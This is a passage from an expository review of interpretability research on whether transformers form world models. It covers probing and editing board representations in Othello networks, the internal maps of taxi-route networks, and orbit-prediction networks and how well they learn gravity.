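To look for the board inside the network, the researchers trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% in every layer. Probes that were themselves small neural networks did much better, and in the seventh layer of the network trained on random games, they misclassified only 1.7% of squares.

Training must have taught the network to do much of the computation that turns a list of moves into a board. A neural-network probe could be doing that computation itself, but an untrained network also passes on information about the moves, and the same kind of probe got 26.2% of squares wrong when applied to that network's seventh layer.

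The next step was to edit the board. A probe's error has a gradient with respect to the activity it reads, just as the training loss has a gradient with respect to the weights. Li and colleagues kept the network and the probe fixed and changed the activity in small steps until the probe reported the board they wanted:

new activity = old activity − step size × gradient of the probe's error

They made these changes at the latest position in the game, starting in a middle layer and repeating them in every layer after it. Changing a single layer wasn't enough, because later layers can bring back information about the old board from earlier positions.

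In the example above, an edit might turn D5 from black to white. C6 then becomes illegal, because a white disc there would no longer trap any black discs. C4 and E6 stay legal, and B5, D3 and F5 become legal. No real game can reach this board, since black's first move always leaves white with one disc and this board has two. A network that uses its encoded board should still predict the new legal moves.

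Li and colleagues tried 1,000 edits that led to possible boards and 1,000 that led to impossible ones. They compared the legal moves on each edited board with the same number of the network's top choices, and counted one error for each illegal move included and each legal move missed. Without an edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the possible boards and 2.59 for the impossible ones. Editing reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06.

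A single change to the encoded board made the network drop some moves and add others, as the rules require, even on boards that could not have appeared in training. Learned associations between particular lists of moves and likely replies would not explain this. The work on maps lacked this kind of evidence.

The researchers also used edits to find which squares a prediction depended on. These were almost always the squares that made the move legal in the network trained on random games, but many other squares also mattered in the one trained on championship games. That makes sense, because experts consider the whole board when choosing among legal moves, so predicting their choices takes more than the rules.

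### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's encoding of the board was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) re-examined the same network and found a linear encoding. The earlier probes had classified discs as black or white, but the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

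Suppose that one direction in the residual stream reads +1 when the disc on a certain square belongs to the player about to move, and −1 when it belongs to the opponent:

| Player about to move | Black disc on the square | White disc on the square |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | −1 |
| White | −1 | +1 |

Across a whole game, black and white discs each have the value +1 about half the time and −1 the other half, so this direction doesn't help a linear probe identify black discs. Adding a second number for whose turn it is doesn't help, because no weighted sum of the two numbers separates black from white in all four cases. A small neural network can combine them, which would explain why the original probes needed one.

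With the new labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with 75.0% with the old labels. The new labels also suit the game better. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" can use the same weights on every turn.

Editing became simpler as well. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" to the stream in each layer:

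new stream = old stream + strength × direction for "mine" on that square

This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, which was about as good as the more elaborate method. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors. The edits worked only when the researchers made them in enough layers.

The linear code also made it easier to trace how the network builds the board. Empty squares are easy to find because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about earlier moves to the current position, and after this step alone a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

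Colours are harder to work out because they depend on the history of flips. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if the disc hadn't flipped. The predictions averaged 0.49 errors against those moves, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

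### Boards that a network encodes but doesn't use

A network can represent the board without using it to choose moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller Othello networks, including one with a single layer and a single attention head that chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes identified about 91% of squares correctly from the first layer of the larger network, and they did about as well on single-layer networks. But when the board represented in the single-layer networks was edited, their predictions didn't change to match. A network with four layers and one head did use its board to choose moves.

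Hazineh and colleagues therefore found by experiment the problem that earlier critics of probing had warned about. Someone who had only decoded the board from the single-layer networks and seen that their moves were mostly legal might reasonably have concluded that the networks used the board to choose moves.

The edit's effect also depends on the layer. Hazineh and colleagues edited the activity in the eight-layer network one layer at a time and found that this worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Editing the last two layers had no effect on the predictions, although the probes were almost perfect there. The network has probably already used the board by that point, and the late layers still contain it.

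The network may also have other ways to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer in which the whole board was correct with the first layer in which the predicted moves were correct. From about move 30, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. Few empty squares remain late in a game, and most of them are more likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict legal moves.

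The network still used its inferred board late in the game, perhaps to refine an earlier guess from the simpler rule. When Nanda and colleagues edited that board in more than one layer after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. Hazineh and colleagues' suggestion that the network might rely only on surface statistics in late games therefore seems too strong.

### A board made by local rules

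*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, proposes that the network computes the board by combining many rules that each cover a small area, rather than by updating the board after each move as a person would.

One of these rules involves a neuron in the second layer. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning the opponent's. This is often right, because the move may have trapped the discs next to A4. But knowing which squares are occupied isn't enough to tell whether the trap was complete. When the rule is wrong, later layers usually correct the colours.

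The rule applies only to those squares. The same pattern one row down needs another rule, so this neuron doesn't contain a general procedure for flipping discs.

Other neurons detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, counting each line that could make each move legal. The researchers found neurons in three of the later layers that together recognised about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Switching off such a neuron in the middle or later layers, except the last, lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and had almost no effect on other squares. Some neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which is a useful clue because corners and edges tend to become available late.

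The researchers call the collection of rules their best guess and say they can't rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm. They also point out that the network, with 25 million weights, may be larger than Othello requires, which would have left room for many separate rules.

In the discussion of the report, one reader explained why a transformer might need rules of this kind. A person who has updated the board can use the result when the next move arrives. In a transformer, attention in a given layer can read only what earlier positions contained at the start of that layer. If the board is finished in layer 5 at one position, the first five layers at the next position can't read it and have to work from the moves and partly computed boards. Another participant thought the network might already be close to the best its architecture allows. A third suggested investigating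 grokking next, because a network that has learned a collection of heuristics seems to be in a similar situation.

If this account is right, the second and third views could both describe the same network, with local rules producing a board that the network then uses. A shared board still has an advantage over separate rules that go directly from moves to moves, because changing one square affects every prediction that depends on it.

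### Other models, and fewer games

The original experiments used one small design, so Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, on the same game records. The largest had about 7 billion weights. After training on the full set of random games, all seven almost always chose legal moves.

Their results also indicate how much data this takes. These are the rates at which two of the models, trained only on Othello, chose an illegal move:

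| Number of training games | GPT-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| 20,000 | 26.8% | 34.4% |
| 200,000 | 13.6% | 17.7% |
| 2 million | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Nearly 24 million | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse, especially when they had few Othello games to learn from. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were about 3% to 6%, even after training on the full set of games. These errors are surprising if the models compute the board accurately, because they should be able to treat their own first move like any other move in the list.

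Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's activity to another's. After mapping, similarity ranged from 69% to 97% in the comparisons they list, though they report up to 99% in their summary. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier experiments.

This comparison is weaker evidence about whether models use the board they infer. The researchers didn't edit the encoded boards, and two models that process the same list of moves may have similar activity for reasons unrelated to the board. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games, so those trained on random games still chose illegal moves about a quarter to a third of the time. The experiment does show that the ability to learn legal moves isn't limited to one small network.

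### Squares that don't matter yet

It's easy to see why training for the next move would teach a network about discs that affect that move. It's harder to see why a network would learn about the rest of the board. Consider the first five squares of a row, with black about to move:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | black | black | white | empty | empty |
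| Second case | white | black | white | empty | empty |

In this row, black has the same options in both cases and can play on square 4 to trap the white disc on square 3. White can then play on square 5 in the second case, trapping all three black discs, but not in the first. The colour of square 1 therefore only matters for white's move.

An ideal predictor's belief state would include square 1, because that square affects the rest of the game. This doesn't explain how gradient descent makes a network encode the square, since the error in predicting black's move contains no information about it.

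Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, answer this by following the corrections that change the weights. They separate each correction into three parts, according to how it relates to the residual stream at one position and layer:

- Direct learning comes from the prediction at that same position. The network learns to encode something there because it helps with the very next token.
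- Pre-caching comes from predictions at later positions, which can use attention to read what the network encoded earlier. The network may therefore learn to encode something now that will help later.
- Circuit sharing comes from everything that doesn't pass through that point in the stream. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a skill it learns where a square matters will also operate where the square doesn't.

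To calculate the three parts, the researchers stop backpropagation at the chosen point and see how the correction changes. With invented numbers for a single weight, the calculation might look like this:

| Source of the error | Correction normally | Correction with the point blocked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at this position | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predictions at later positions | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

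The direct part is 0.3 and the pre-caching part is 0.1. Circuit sharing accounts for the 0.9 (0.2 plus 0.7) that remains when the point is blocked. The three parts add up to the whole correction of 1.3, and Rofin and colleagues prove that the parts always sum to the whole.

### Two small tasks

Rofin and colleagues first tested the idea on tasks simple enough that they could tell what a network needs to know. In one task, each sequence has ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then ten copies of whichever token was most common, with ties broken at random. Knowing the most common token so far doesn't help predict the next one during the first ten tokens, but it is essential afterwards.

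They trained some networks with pre-caching blocked, using a method that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024. The method stops corrections from passing through attention to earlier positions, although the network can still read those positions. In other networks, they prevented circuit sharing by using one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. Some networks had both restrictions.

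During the random part of the sequence, the most common token was hardest to find with probes when both restrictions applied. Removing either one made it easier to find, so each path can lead a network to encode something that isn't useful yet.

In the second, harder task, each of the last ten tokens had to match the token that most often followed "A" in the first ten. A natural solution uses two steps of attention, the first to mark each token that comes after an "A" and the second to count the marked tokens. The marks are useless for predicting the random tokens, but the second step depends on them. Networks with pre-caching chose the first answer token correctly at least 99% of the time, while those without it did so only 76% of the time.

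Circuit sharing can't replace pre-caching in such a case. It can spread a skill that is useful at one position to others, but the marks are never directly useful at any position, so without pre-caching, training wouldn't lead the network to learn them.

### What trains each square

Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on about 5 million Othello games of random legal moves. They counted a disc as useful for the next prediction if changing its colour would change the set of legal moves. Probes read useful discs better than the others in every layer, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

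They then trained the network again from the same initial weights, with the same games in the same order. At each step, they measured how much each part of the correction moved the encoding of a disc towards its final form. A positive total means that the path helped to build the encoding. The units have no meaning by themselves, but the ranges, which are 95% confidence intervals, can be compared:

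| Path | Discs that affect the next legal moves | Discs that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning didn't reliably teach the network about discs that had no effect on the next moves. The network learned these discs less well, through the other two paths, mostly circuit sharing. The same weights compute a disc's colour whether or not it affects the next moves, and nothing in training suppresses the computation when it isn't needed.

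With pre-caching blocked throughout training, the network also trained less stably, its predictions never became as good, and the board was much harder to read from its activity.

This is a convincing explanation of why the board is uneven but mostly complete. It may also help explain other researchers' finding that Othello networks confuse boards with the same legal next moves. But the measurements come from one training run of a fairly small network, and cover only 16 central squares at every fourth move. The results for individual squares were noisy, so the exact balance between the paths could easily differ in another network.

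### The same paths in stories

Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories, using passages of 64 tokens. Blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which means the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token fell from about 8% to less than 4%.

Probes could identify simple grammar (parts of speech and grammatical roles) about equally well in models trained with and without pre-caching, and in normal models most of these features came much more from direct learning. Grammar usually helps predict the immediate next word. After "the", for example, a noun or an adjective is much more likely than a verb.

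Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked a passage's position in the original story. In the middle layers, it contributed more to this feature than direct learning did. The models apparently need pre-caching for something less local than grammar, but this feature doesn't explain most of the rise in loss.

Retraining a large model to measure the three paths would take too much compute, so for Gemma 2 2B the researchers used an estimate based on the finished model. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the total effect on later ones. Features related to code and the formal structure of text were especially common at both extremes. The method gives some evidence about how the finished model uses its features, but much less about how they developed.

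Delayed effects don't by themselves imply planning. A feature can help later computations without containing a prediction of what comes later, as the marks in the second toy task show. Features with mostly delayed effects also contributed less than other features to linear predictions of tokens further ahead.

### From a board game to ordinary text

Othello shows that training on the next token can produce a world model that a network uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later set conditions for a world model, and Othello meets them fairly well. A simple map from the raw list of moves doesn't recover the board, because a disc's colour depends on the whole sequence. The correct output doesn't determine the board either, because different boards can have the same legal moves. The edits also provide evidence that the network uses the board, which those conditions don't require.

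The strongest version of the word-statistics view is therefore wrong about what the training objective can produce. The network learned from statistics, as any language model does, but those statistics were enough for it to build and use an internal representation of the board.

Language models may not do the same with the subjects of ordinary text, because Othello is unusually well suited to learning a world model. Its rules are few and exact, every move in the training data obeys them, and the list of moves determines the whole board. The main network also trained on 20 million games, or more than a billion moves, all played on a board of 64 squares. Ordinary text leaves out most of what is happening in the situations it describes, and much of what it includes is vague or false.

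The championship network better shows what happens with less data and more complicated choices. It still chose illegal moves about 5% of the time, and even the best probes were wrong on 9.4% of squares. The rules were the same, and the network did represent the board, but considerably less accurately.

Othello also makes it easy to know what to look for, because each square has only three possible states. Even so, researchers started with the wrong labels. With a story, they would have to guess how a model divides up the characters, objects and beliefs before a probe could find them, and a failed probe might mean only that they had guessed wrong.

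The three paths should apply beyond the Othello board, because they follow from how transformers train. For example, passages in which someone goes to look for a character's keys might train a language model to encode where she left them, and the model might then encode this in other passages too. If the Othello results are a guide, it would encode the location less reliably where the keys don't affect the next word, and its overall accuracy would depend on how often the location helped predict the training text.

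## Whether the pieces form one coherent model: taxi routes and planetary orbits

The Othello experiments mostly checked one square or one prediction at a time. A network could do well on such checks even if its pieces didn't fit together, like two neighbourhood maps that show the bridge between them in different places. Researchers have looked for this problem in networks trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits, because they can compare the results with a correct street map and a correct law of motion.

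### Learning Manhattan from directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A training sequence gives the start, the destination and a list of moves, such as north, north-west and east, followed by a token for arrival. It omits the intersections in between, so the network has to infer the taxi's position from the moves, much as an Othello network must infer the board.

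The researchers trained separate networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. On new trips, each network's top prediction for the next move was legal almost every time. Between 96% and 99% of complete routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

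Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has a map, though. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect 4 on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the board is full. Any column with space left is a legal move, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Their compression test checks further ahead in the route. It takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same final destination. Both have the same legal continuations, because these depend only on where the taxi is now. The test samples the network's continuations after one route, then checks whether the network also gives every step a probability above 1% after the other route. A network with a coherent map should pass nearly every time.

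In a detour test, the researchers replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones, always leaving a valid way to reach the destination. These are the results for the three networks:

| Training routes | Current intersection found by a probe | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of moves replaced | Valid routes, 75% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
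| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk network did much better than the others but still failed the compression test half the time. When detours replaced 75% of its moves with the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability, it completed only 51% of routes.

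Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the random-walk network's routes imply. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of places and used a program that adds a false street only when a route can't otherwise fit. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. As a control, they took correct routes and changed moves at random, as often as the network made mistakes. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the network's map was itself incoherent, rather than a good map used with occasional mistakes.

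### A good map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a very good map in the internal activity of the random-walk network. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the network's activity over many visits to it and subtracting the average over all intersections. On new rides, these directions correctly identified 99.6% of intersections on at least 90% of the visits to each.

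The researchers then tested whether the network uses these directions. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted its direction from the residual stream and added the direction for the other. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network chose the move that would have been right at the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used the directions of random intersections.

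A map needs the streets between intersections as well as the intersections themselves. So Beckmann and colleagues added one intersection's direction to the stream, gave the network a move, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of streets and among the top five for 93.3%. They also trained linear probes to predict where each move leads. At intersections left out of that training, the probes were right for 89.2% of legal moves.

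The network also encodes the bearing of the destination as an angle on a circle in the residual stream. When the researchers set this "goal compass" to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled that way for the next 12 moves, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, the network's success rate at reaching destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of its moves were still legal. The network therefore uses largely separate mechanisms to follow the streets and to head for its destination.

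### How a good map leads to illegal moves

The network keeps a running estimate of the taxi's position by using attention to retrieve its recent estimates. When Beckmann and colleagues erased those recent estimates in rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of a readout of the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

The intersection directions are in superposition: most of their variation fits into 244 dimensions, so they overlap. The nearest neighbour of an intersection direction is 48 degrees away on average. Activity along one direction therefore also registers on the neighbour, at about 0.67 times the strength. Other directions overlap less. With invented numbers of a realistic size, the readings might look like this:

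| Strength of the signal for the true intersection | Reading on a close neighbour (overlap 0.67) | Gap | Reading on a looser neighbour (overlap 0.38) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 335 | 165 | 190 | 310 |
| 240 | 161 | 79 | 91 | 149 |

Unrelated activity adds noise to every reading, typically around 50 or 60 but sometimes much more. A strong signal usually separates the readings enough that the true intersection still has the highest one. But when the signal weakens, noise can give the wrong intersection the highest reading, and the network then favours moves that are legal there but may not be legal where the taxi is.

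The signal weakens most when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. Random-walk training rides typically started 9 moves from the destination, but the rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map typically started 32 moves away. Beckmann and colleagues found that positions with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 still to go account for 0.1% of positions in rides like those in training and 5.4% in the map-drawing rides. But 57% of the illegal moves that ended the map-drawing rides happened at these positions. Noise also grows with the length of the ride.

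In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the strongest intersection was a wrong one whose direction overlapped with that of the right one. In another quarter, the right intersection was still the strongest, but wrong ones active alongside it raised the probability of an illegal move. In 29%, the signal was so weak that a mostly unrelated intersection was the strongest instead. Most of the rest involved a separate feature that promotes giving up and stopping.

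Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by repairing the network's activity just before it made an illegal move. In cases where an overlapping intersection had taken over, removing its activity cut the probability of illegal moves by 55%. Clearing all noise from the position signal cut it by 80%, and strengthening the correct signal cut it by 56%.

They also strengthened the correct position after every move, throughout all three of the earlier tests:

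| | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Map-drawing rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides that reach the destination despite the worst detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The repair uses the taxi's true position, which the researchers worked out from the real map, so it tests the explanation but isn't a practical fix. The results support the explanation fairly well, especially for illegal moves in ordinary long rides. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so either the repair was incomplete or the network has other weaknesses.

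The readout from inside the network put both routes at the correct intersection in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the compression test. The failures arose later, as the continuations grew long. When the two routes stayed the same and only the destination changed, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to 4 moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away.

The test is also strict. It samples 30 continuations, and a single step with too low a probability fails the pair. If each continuation has 80 moves, the network must avoid failing on any of 2,400 predictions. A network that had an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of failing each prediction would pass only about 30% of the time, even if it always started from the right place on a perfect map.

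### Intersections with the same legal moves

The map's directions tend to overlap more for intersections with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, so that one group might contain all those with exits to the north and east only. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. They call this pattern affordance packing, after "affordance", the psychologists' term for what a place or object allows someone to do.

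This arrangement makes many mistakes harmless. If the network confuses two intersections that both have exits to the north and east, it still tends to predict legal moves. Its estimates from the previous few moves can then help correct the position before the mistake causes trouble. Most of the mistakes Beckmann and colleagues observed were harmless in this way.

The grouping probably begins as a quick way to reduce the training loss. In a smaller network tracked for 300,000 training steps, the groups appeared before the readout could identify most individual intersections. By step 1,500, the network predicted the exact set of legal moves for 87% of intersections, but the readout could reliably identify only 9% of them. By the end, the readout could reliably identify 99.6%, and the grouping had loosened somewhat. This order makes sense because the network first reduces its prediction error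 by learning which moves are legal. Telling two similar intersections apart helps only later in the ride, when their streets lead to different places.

### What the re-analysis changes

Beckmann and colleagues have good evidence that Vafa and colleagues were wrong about the random-walk network's map. The network represents the intersections and most of the streets, and uses its position on the map to choose moves. The control with random mistakes doesn't rule out such a map, because the network's mistakes occur mostly in rare situations and tend to be moves that are legal at particular wrong intersections. These mistakes could distort a reconstructed map more than the same number of random ones.

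The network is still unreliable. Even an accurate map is little help to someone who needs directions after a series of road closures if the network fails to track their position on it.

The original conclusion may also be right about the networks trained on shortest paths. The same readout reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other, and probes for where streets lead had accuracies of only 23.5% and 12.2%. In the plain shortest-path network, a trained probe identified the position with 92% accuracy, but editing along the probe's directions changed the next move as intended in only about a fifth of cases.

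The variety of the routes seems to matter more than the amount of training. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so a network can predict them well without learning how to recover from one. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between the networks, because the one trained on shortest paths with traffic processed about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk network.

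Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on their tests, while the one trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board.

### Planetary orbits and the inductive bias probe

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse, with the sun at one of its two focal points. This was enough to predict orbits accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun, and his laws also apply to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had also learned Newton's laws.

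The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and recorded the positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, with an R-squared above 0.9999, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data.

The inductive bias probe tests how a trained network learns something new. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so the rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. If training has given the network a model of the world, it should learn rules that fit that model.

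In the Othello version of the test, the researchers give each possible board a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network further on a few labelled games and see what it predicts for others. Because the labels are random, no prediction for a new board is right or wrong, but two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same prediction. Over many random labellings, different boards should often get different predictions.

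A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning the game didn't make the network any more likely to use the board when learning something new.

When the researchers trained Othello networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often had some squares wrong but still had exactly the right legal moves. The inductive bias probe showed the same pattern. After further training, the networks gave more similar predictions for different boards with the same legal moves. This fits the finding that Othello networks encode squares less well when they don't affect the next move. The pattern also resembles affordance packing, but the taxi network could still distinguish most of the similar intersections.

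### Five laws of gravity

Newton's law makes the force between a planet and the sun proportional to the product of their masses, divided by the square of the distance between them:

force ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained the orbit network further to predict this force for planets in our solar system, using 1% of the true values, but its predictions were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions.

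The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the researchers ran the same procedure on a predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics rather than a single law.

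One problem with this conclusion is that the network didn't need forces for its original task. Kepler could predict where a planet would go next from its ellipse and its speed along it. A network that did the same would be using a compact, general rule rather than a collection of heuristics, and the force experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on 100 simpler tasks, whose answers were weighted sums of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It did poorly on these too. This is harder to explain by saying that the network had learned no more than Kepler's laws, because predicting an orbit requires at least the planet's position and some information about its motion.

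### Retests of the orbit network

Further training changes the weights, so it might damage the knowledge the researchers wanted to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) tests this by repeating the solar-system experiment both with further training, as before, and with a probe that reads the force from the activity of the unchanged network.

After further training, the correlation between the predicted and true forces was close to zero for the inner planets and about −0.9 for Jupiter, as though the sun were pushing Jupiter away. With the unchanged network, the correlation was above 0.85 for the same planets. The probe was less accurate for Venus and Uranus. For Uranus, it predicted the direction of the force correctly but not its strength.

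This is good evidence that a network can have the information and still do poorly after further training, but weaker evidence that this network had learned Newton's law. On a nearly circular orbit, the force points from the planet to the sun and hardly changes in strength, so it is the planet's position relative to the sun, reversed and rescaled. A probe could therefore score well by reading the position. Even a perfect reading of the force wouldn't show that the network uses it to predict the orbit.

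Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network failed to learn Newton's laws and attribute this to its design. Dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins gives the network 7,000 unrelated tokens. Their vectors start out random, so the network has to learn from the orbits that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 10.

The network learned the coordinates only roughly. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear map from the finished network's token vectors to the true coordinates, R-squared was about 0.86. Because the coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units, that means a typical error of about 11 units, or 11 times the Earth's distance from the sun. Newton's law requires the distance to the sun, which these vectors don't provide with any precision. Later layers might still work out that distance less directly, and the network's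 accurate predictions suggest that it can relate nearby positions somehow.

In smaller experiments with points moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins and the amount of data:

1 − R-squared ≈ 0.52 × bins^1.33 / tokens^1.15

By this formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Using fewer bins makes the map easier to learn but makes the predictions coarser.

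### Changing the training to get forces

A network can avoid the problem by receiving coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to small errors that build up as the network predicts one position after another. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With this change, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

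The resulting network behaved like Kepler, using many past positions to fit an ellipse and then continuing the curve. To get it to behave more like Newton, Liu and colleagues limited attention to the most recent positions. Over a short interval, Newton's laws need only two positions to give an approximate third:

next position ≈ current position + (current − previous position) + acceleration × interval²

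The part in brackets continues the planet's present motion, and the acceleration, caused by the sun's pull, bends the path. With so few positions, a network has little data to fit a curve to, so calculating the pull becomes the easier solution. Liu and colleagues report that networks trained this way represent the gravitational force internally.

So an ordinary transformer can learn either an ellipse or a force from the same kind of data, depending on how much of the past it can use. However, the task was simpler than the original, with one planet circling a fixed sun whose pull followed the same formula in every example. The researchers also knew in advance that two positions are enough to predict the next one. A language model couldn't work under the same restriction, because the next word in a story depends on much more than the last few words.

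### Training a network to summarise the past

A more general way to encourage a compact world model is to change the training objective. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so next-token training puts little pressure on it to summarise the situation at each position. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds that pressure by training a second, small network alongside the transformer. This network predicts the transformer's next hidden state from the current hidden state and the next token, and its error becomes part of the loss for both networks. After training, the transformer can work without the second network.

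In the repeating cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit, for example, "10" and "01" give the same odds for the next token but require different predictions for the token after that. If the transformer had the same hidden state for both, the small network would have to predict two different next states from identical inputs whenever a 0 followed. To reduce this error, the transformer has to give the two sequences different hidden states from the start.

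Teoh and colleagues prove that if both networks make perfect predictions, the hidden state must be a belief state. It then contains everything in the text so far that helps predict the rest. They tested the method on the random-walk taxi data and compared it with multi-token prediction, which trains the network to predict several tokens ahead:

| | Next-token training | Multi-token prediction | Next-latent prediction |
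|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes for unusual trips | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Compression score | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Dimensions used by the hidden states (effective number) | 160 | 58 | 53 |
| Valid routes with 75% random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |

The method clearly produced more compact hidden states, and a map drawn from its routes had fewer false streets. But some of the improvement over the original taxi network came from longer training. The network trained on ordinary next-token prediction for six passes through the data scored 0.65 on compression, compared with 0.50 for Vafa and colleagues' larger network, which was trained for one pass.

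Beckmann and colleagues examined the internals of the same two types of network. Probes for where streets lead were right 94.8% of the time with next-latent prediction and 81.9% without it, and the network trained with it lost track of its position less than half as often. But the better map did little to improve performance on rides with the worst detours, where the network reached the destination 78.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for ordinary training.

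The gains on ordinary text were small too. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. At its best setting, next-latent prediction raised the average score on multiple-choice tests from 58.8% to 59.2%, but made the model slightly worse at predicting the next token.

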